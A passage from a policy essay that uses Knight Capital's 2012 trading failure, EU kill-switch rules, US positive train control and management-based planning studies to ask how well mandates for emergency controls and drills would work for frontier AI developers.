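During those 45 minutes, staff tried a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old Power Peg code on those servers then responded to the marker too, and the flood of orders grew. A rollback restores the old software but not the conditions it used to run in, and Knight's incoming orders had changed. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by returning customers to an older model without checking how it handles the tools and instructions those customers have since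 written for the new one.

Knight was not short of controls, and several of them registered the problem:

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic e-mails about the error, starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A $2m limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected | Nothing connected the limit to the system that sent orders |
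| A tool for monitoring positions | It raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high |
| Automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group | It did not cover the order router |

If the $6.65bn had built up evenly, the positions would have grown by about $2.5m a second. At that rate, a $2m limit connected to the router would have stopped the orders within about a second.

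Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm against the rule in 2011 and concluded that it passed. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Employees later disagreed about whether some of the regular reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive's certificate similarly stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

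Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5m. It fixed the system responsible but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. For AI, the corresponding distinction is between requiring a plan and requiring a capability. The market access rule did require an actual control, a limit that automatically blocks orders, but Knight lacked it for a year and its own paperwork helped hide the gap. A capability requirement can therefore also be met only on paper if the company alone judges whether it complies.

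Larger fines might not have helped. The SEC fined Knight $12m, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost through its own mistake, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident but failed to notice that it was exposed, so an outside test of the router would probably have done more than the threat of a larger fine.

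Knight's case shows that a large, heavily supervised firm could leave a central control unbuilt after the deadline. But one disaster is not enough to judge whether the rule worked overall. Other brokers may have installed automatic limits because of it, and a limit that stops a runaway program in the first second does not make the news.

Since January 2018, EU rules have explicitly required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability in an emergency to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Similarly, an AI developer needs a list of a model's running copies before it can withdraw the model.

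Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because its router kept sending new ones that exchanges filled. The firm also had to block new orders at their source, which is why the EU rules pair the kill function with automatic limits on outgoing orders. It is unclear whether the EU's explicit wording has led to faster or more reliable shutdowns than the American rule, since firms have little reason to publish how often they use the switch.

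### Positive train control

Positive train control stops or slows a train automatically when its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. US accident investigators had recommended such systems for decades, but railroads had installed them on only a few lines. Congress made the technology compulsory in 2008, shortly after a commuter train collided with a freight train in Los Angeles. The law set a deadline of 31 December 2015, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control* (2015).

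Most railroads missed the deadline. Three months before it, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO reviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and another three had no estimated date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time, and they might not have been able to use it fully because they shared track with railroads that were not ready.

The shared track explains much of the delay. A phone maker can add a lock to its own product, but train control needs equipment on the locomotive, beside the track and in a control centre, all linked by radio. One company's freight trains also have to communicate with another company's equipment. GAO reported in 2013 that 37 railroads had to comply and that the work affected nearly every part of their main-line operations. Suppliers had not finished developing some components when Congress set the deadline. Railroads also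 needed radio spectrum and permission for thousands of trackside antennas, and publicly funded commuter lines had trouble paying.

GAO found that the Federal Railroad Administration's oversight was too weak to monitor individual railroads' progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension*. Closer monitoring would not have produced the missing components, but Congress could have learned earlier that the deadline was unrealistic.

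By autumn 2015 the penalty for missing the deadline had become hard to enforce. Several railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some hazardous chemicals after the deadline rather than operate illegally. Congress responded in October by extending the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed their equipment, trained their staff and met other milestones. At the end of December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration reported that the system was operating on all the required lines.

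When nearly every company misses a deadline and the public depends on the service, a regulator can't credibly threaten to close the industry. Regulators of frontier AI could face the same problem if hospitals and banks relied on several models whose developers had all failed to prepare a fallback. The milestones in the railroads' extension were easier to enforce, because a railroad that had not bought its radios by a given date could not blame its neighbours' software.

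Of the cases here, the railroad case offers the best evidence that a mandate caused companies to adopt a control. Railroads had declined for years to install the control nationally. The regulator estimated that it would cost far more than its expected safety benefit, so the railroads were unlikely to install it without a law. The control was in place on the required lines twelve years after Congress passed one.

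The same fact also counts against the mandate, because a rule can get a control fully adopted and still cost more than the accidents it prevents. Legislators who cite positive train control as a precedent for AI would need to argue separately that corrections are worth their cost.

### When a duty to plan is enough

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer compare a duty to plan with requiring a particular technology or a particular result. They argue that planning duties suit problems where officials cannot easily measure the result and companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technology to fit them all. Frontier AI fits much of this description because, although it has few companies, it changes very fast.

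The theory also explains when a plan by itself will change anything. Let C be the company's cost of planning and M its net gain from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only by planning, so until then it has only an expected value, E(M).

| | Carrying out the plan pays (M > 0) | Carrying out the plan costs more than it saves (M < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile, E(M) > C | No mandate needed | Require the company to carry out its plan |
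| Planning does not look worthwhile, E(M) < C | Require planning | Require both |

In the earlier example, preparation cost a developer $40m a year and saved it $20m. If writing the plan accounts for $1m of that cost, M is −$19m, and a developer that is only required to plan will write the plan but not carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer think this bottom-right case is probably the most common.

But if the same developer learns through planning that an up-to-date list of running copies costs $1m and saves it $3m in a typical year, it will keep the list without further compulsion. A planning duty is therefore likely to get developers to adopt the inexpensive parts of preparation but not the expensive ones.

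A company that must carry out its plan has a reason to leave out any hazard that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector would not find without the company's help. The officials who read the plans need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

American food regulators were at first poorly equipped to check the safety plans they required. From the late 1990s, meat, poultry and fish processors had to identify the points at which food could become contaminated, set limits for each point and record what they did. Three years into the fish programme, most processors' plans still did not meet the requirements. Inspectors visited each processor once a year, and about half the time the product line they had come to inspect was not running. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat and poultry plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the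 plan was adequate. When specialists examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, and at 42 of these the analysis of hazards was incomplete.

Food nevertheless became safer, with Salmonella in meat and poultry falling by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. But the department introduced limits for bacteria and a testing programme in the same reform as the planning duties, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from the plans and how much from producers knowing that their meat would be tested.

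Other results that Coglianese and Lazer collect have similar problems. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of two federal planning rules on chemical accidents dates from 1992, halfway through that period. Massachusetts reported a 41% fall in companies' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 under a law that required them to write plans but not to follow them. But emissions fell faster than the national average in much of New England, including states without such a law.

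### Bennear's study of pollution planning

In the 1990s, fourteen US states required factories to plan reductions in toxic chemicals. Lori Snyder Bennear, an environmental economist, made a better comparison by using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether releases changed more at plants under a planning law than at similar plants in states without one. A national trend, such as cleaner technology or a new federal law, would affect both groups, so it would not explain a difference between them.

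Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the planning laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. This is the strongest evidence in this group that requiring companies to plan can change what they do and not only what they write.

The study has limits that matter for AI. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have had more active regulators or more demanding residents. Plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a second study of such programmes, found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A fall in reported releases may therefore mean that plants polluted less or that they reported less honestly.

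Pollution is also unusually well suited to planning, because a factory that uses less of a chemical buys less of it and may therefore find savings as it plans. By contrast, most spending on preparing to withdraw a model saves the developer no money in a normal year.

Coglianese and Nash describe three other studies of efforts to improve environmental management, with mixed results. In the first, factories that had adopted a formal management system because a customer demanded it reported fewer spills and better recycling than factories without one, but no difference in several other respects. In the second, some 300 metal-finishing firms that joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 showed large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme began. The third concluded that inspections and enforcement had played a major part in a campaign to clean up Boston's Charles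 River. Several experts at the conference where researchers presented this work doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large capital investments.

In July 2023, Congress let the legal authority for US chemical-facility security rules expire. The rules had required facilities to prepare security plans, and after the lapse officials could no longer reject a plan or insist on inspecting a site. Because compulsory inspections ended too, the lapse provides little evidence of how much security companies maintain when it is not required, such as whether they kept their guards and fences. It does show that a programme that depends on periodic renewal can stop without anyone deciding that it has failed.

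### Which features went with real adoption

The table compares the rules on four features that might explain the results.

| Rule | Function required | Deadline | Check by someone outside the company | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's phone law | One lock, offered at set-up | Met a fixed date | Anyone with a new phone could see the prompt | Every smartphone maker selling in the state |
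| US market access rule | Several controls across changing software | Fixed, but Knight was not ready | None that found Knight's gap in time | All brokers with direct access |
| Positive train control | One function, but a system shared by many companies | Missed, then extended with milestones | Regulator had to certify each system | All required main lines |
| State pollution planning | A process, with controls left to the plant | Varied by state | Varied by state | Larger users of toxic chemicals in 14 states |

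Simplicity seems to affect how quickly companies adopt a measure more than whether they eventually adopt it. The phone lock spread within about two years and train control took twelve, but both reached the intended companies. A firm deadline helped only where companies could meet it with existing technology. For AI, this favours an early deadline for basic functions, such as blocking an account, and staged milestones for fallbacks that customers have to test.

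The cases differ more clearly in whether outsiders could check compliance. Any customer can see that a phone lacks a prompt, and a railroad could not switch its system on just by declaring that it complied. Knight's missing limit was not visible until the morning it was needed. A rollback tool is more like Knight's limit than a phone prompt, because its absence could also go unnoticed until it is needed, so drills with a measured response time are especially important in an AI rule.

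Mandates that applied to every company protected those that complied from losing business to rivals that didn't. For example, no railroad could undercut another by leaving out train control on a required line. AI developers abroad and open-weight models can escape a national rule more easily than railroads can.

These patterns come from a handful of cases, and the features tend to occur together. California's phone law required a simple function, set an achievable date, had an obvious test and applied broadly, so we cannot tell from its results which of these features mattered.

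Famous examples may also be unrepresentative. People remember Knight because it lost a fortune and phone kill switches because phone theft fell. Many other rules about emergency stops and backup plans have received no attention from journalists or economists. Some may have worked perfectly, and others may have been ignored for decades. The famous cases could therefore make mandates look more or less effective than they are, and adding more of them would not remove this bias.

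This problem affects Bennear's study least, because it covers ordinary plants in every state that passed a planning law, whether or not anything memorable happened there. A similar study of emergency controls would list every mandate that legislatures passed in some period, regardless of how it turned out, and then record how many companies had a working control by the deadline. Until someone does this, the cases are more useful for identifying how mandates can fail than for predicting how often they succeed.

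### Where AI differs

Frontier models change every few months, whereas a phone lock or a train-control system does roughly the same job for years after installation. A mandate modelled on train control, which required one long project and ended with a certificate, would be out of date almost immediately. Knight's failure came from a routine update, which supports the earlier argument for an extra drill after each major release.

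Frontier AI developers are much easier to inspect because there are so few of them. The federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, and two of the Department of Agriculture's largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every food-safety plan in their areas could take up to five more years. A regulator responsible for a dozen AI developers could examine each one every year and attend its drills.

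But a dozen companies are too few for a study like Bennear's. If three developers improve after a law takes effect, the cause could be the law, a frightening incident or a new chief security officer, and researchers would have no large group of similar developers elsewhere to compare them with.

The most severe AI failures may also be too rare for anyone to tell whether a mandate is working. By contrast, thieves test phone locks every day, and laboratories can sample meat every week. Suppose a mandate cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 82% without the mandate (0.98^10) and 90% with it (0.99^10), so such a decade would hardly show whether the mandate had halved the risk or done nothing.

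Regulators therefore cannot wait for accident data before judging whether developers are prepared. They would have to rely on drill results, which are an imperfect substitute because a developer can do well in drills and still face an emergency that nobody thought to rehearse.
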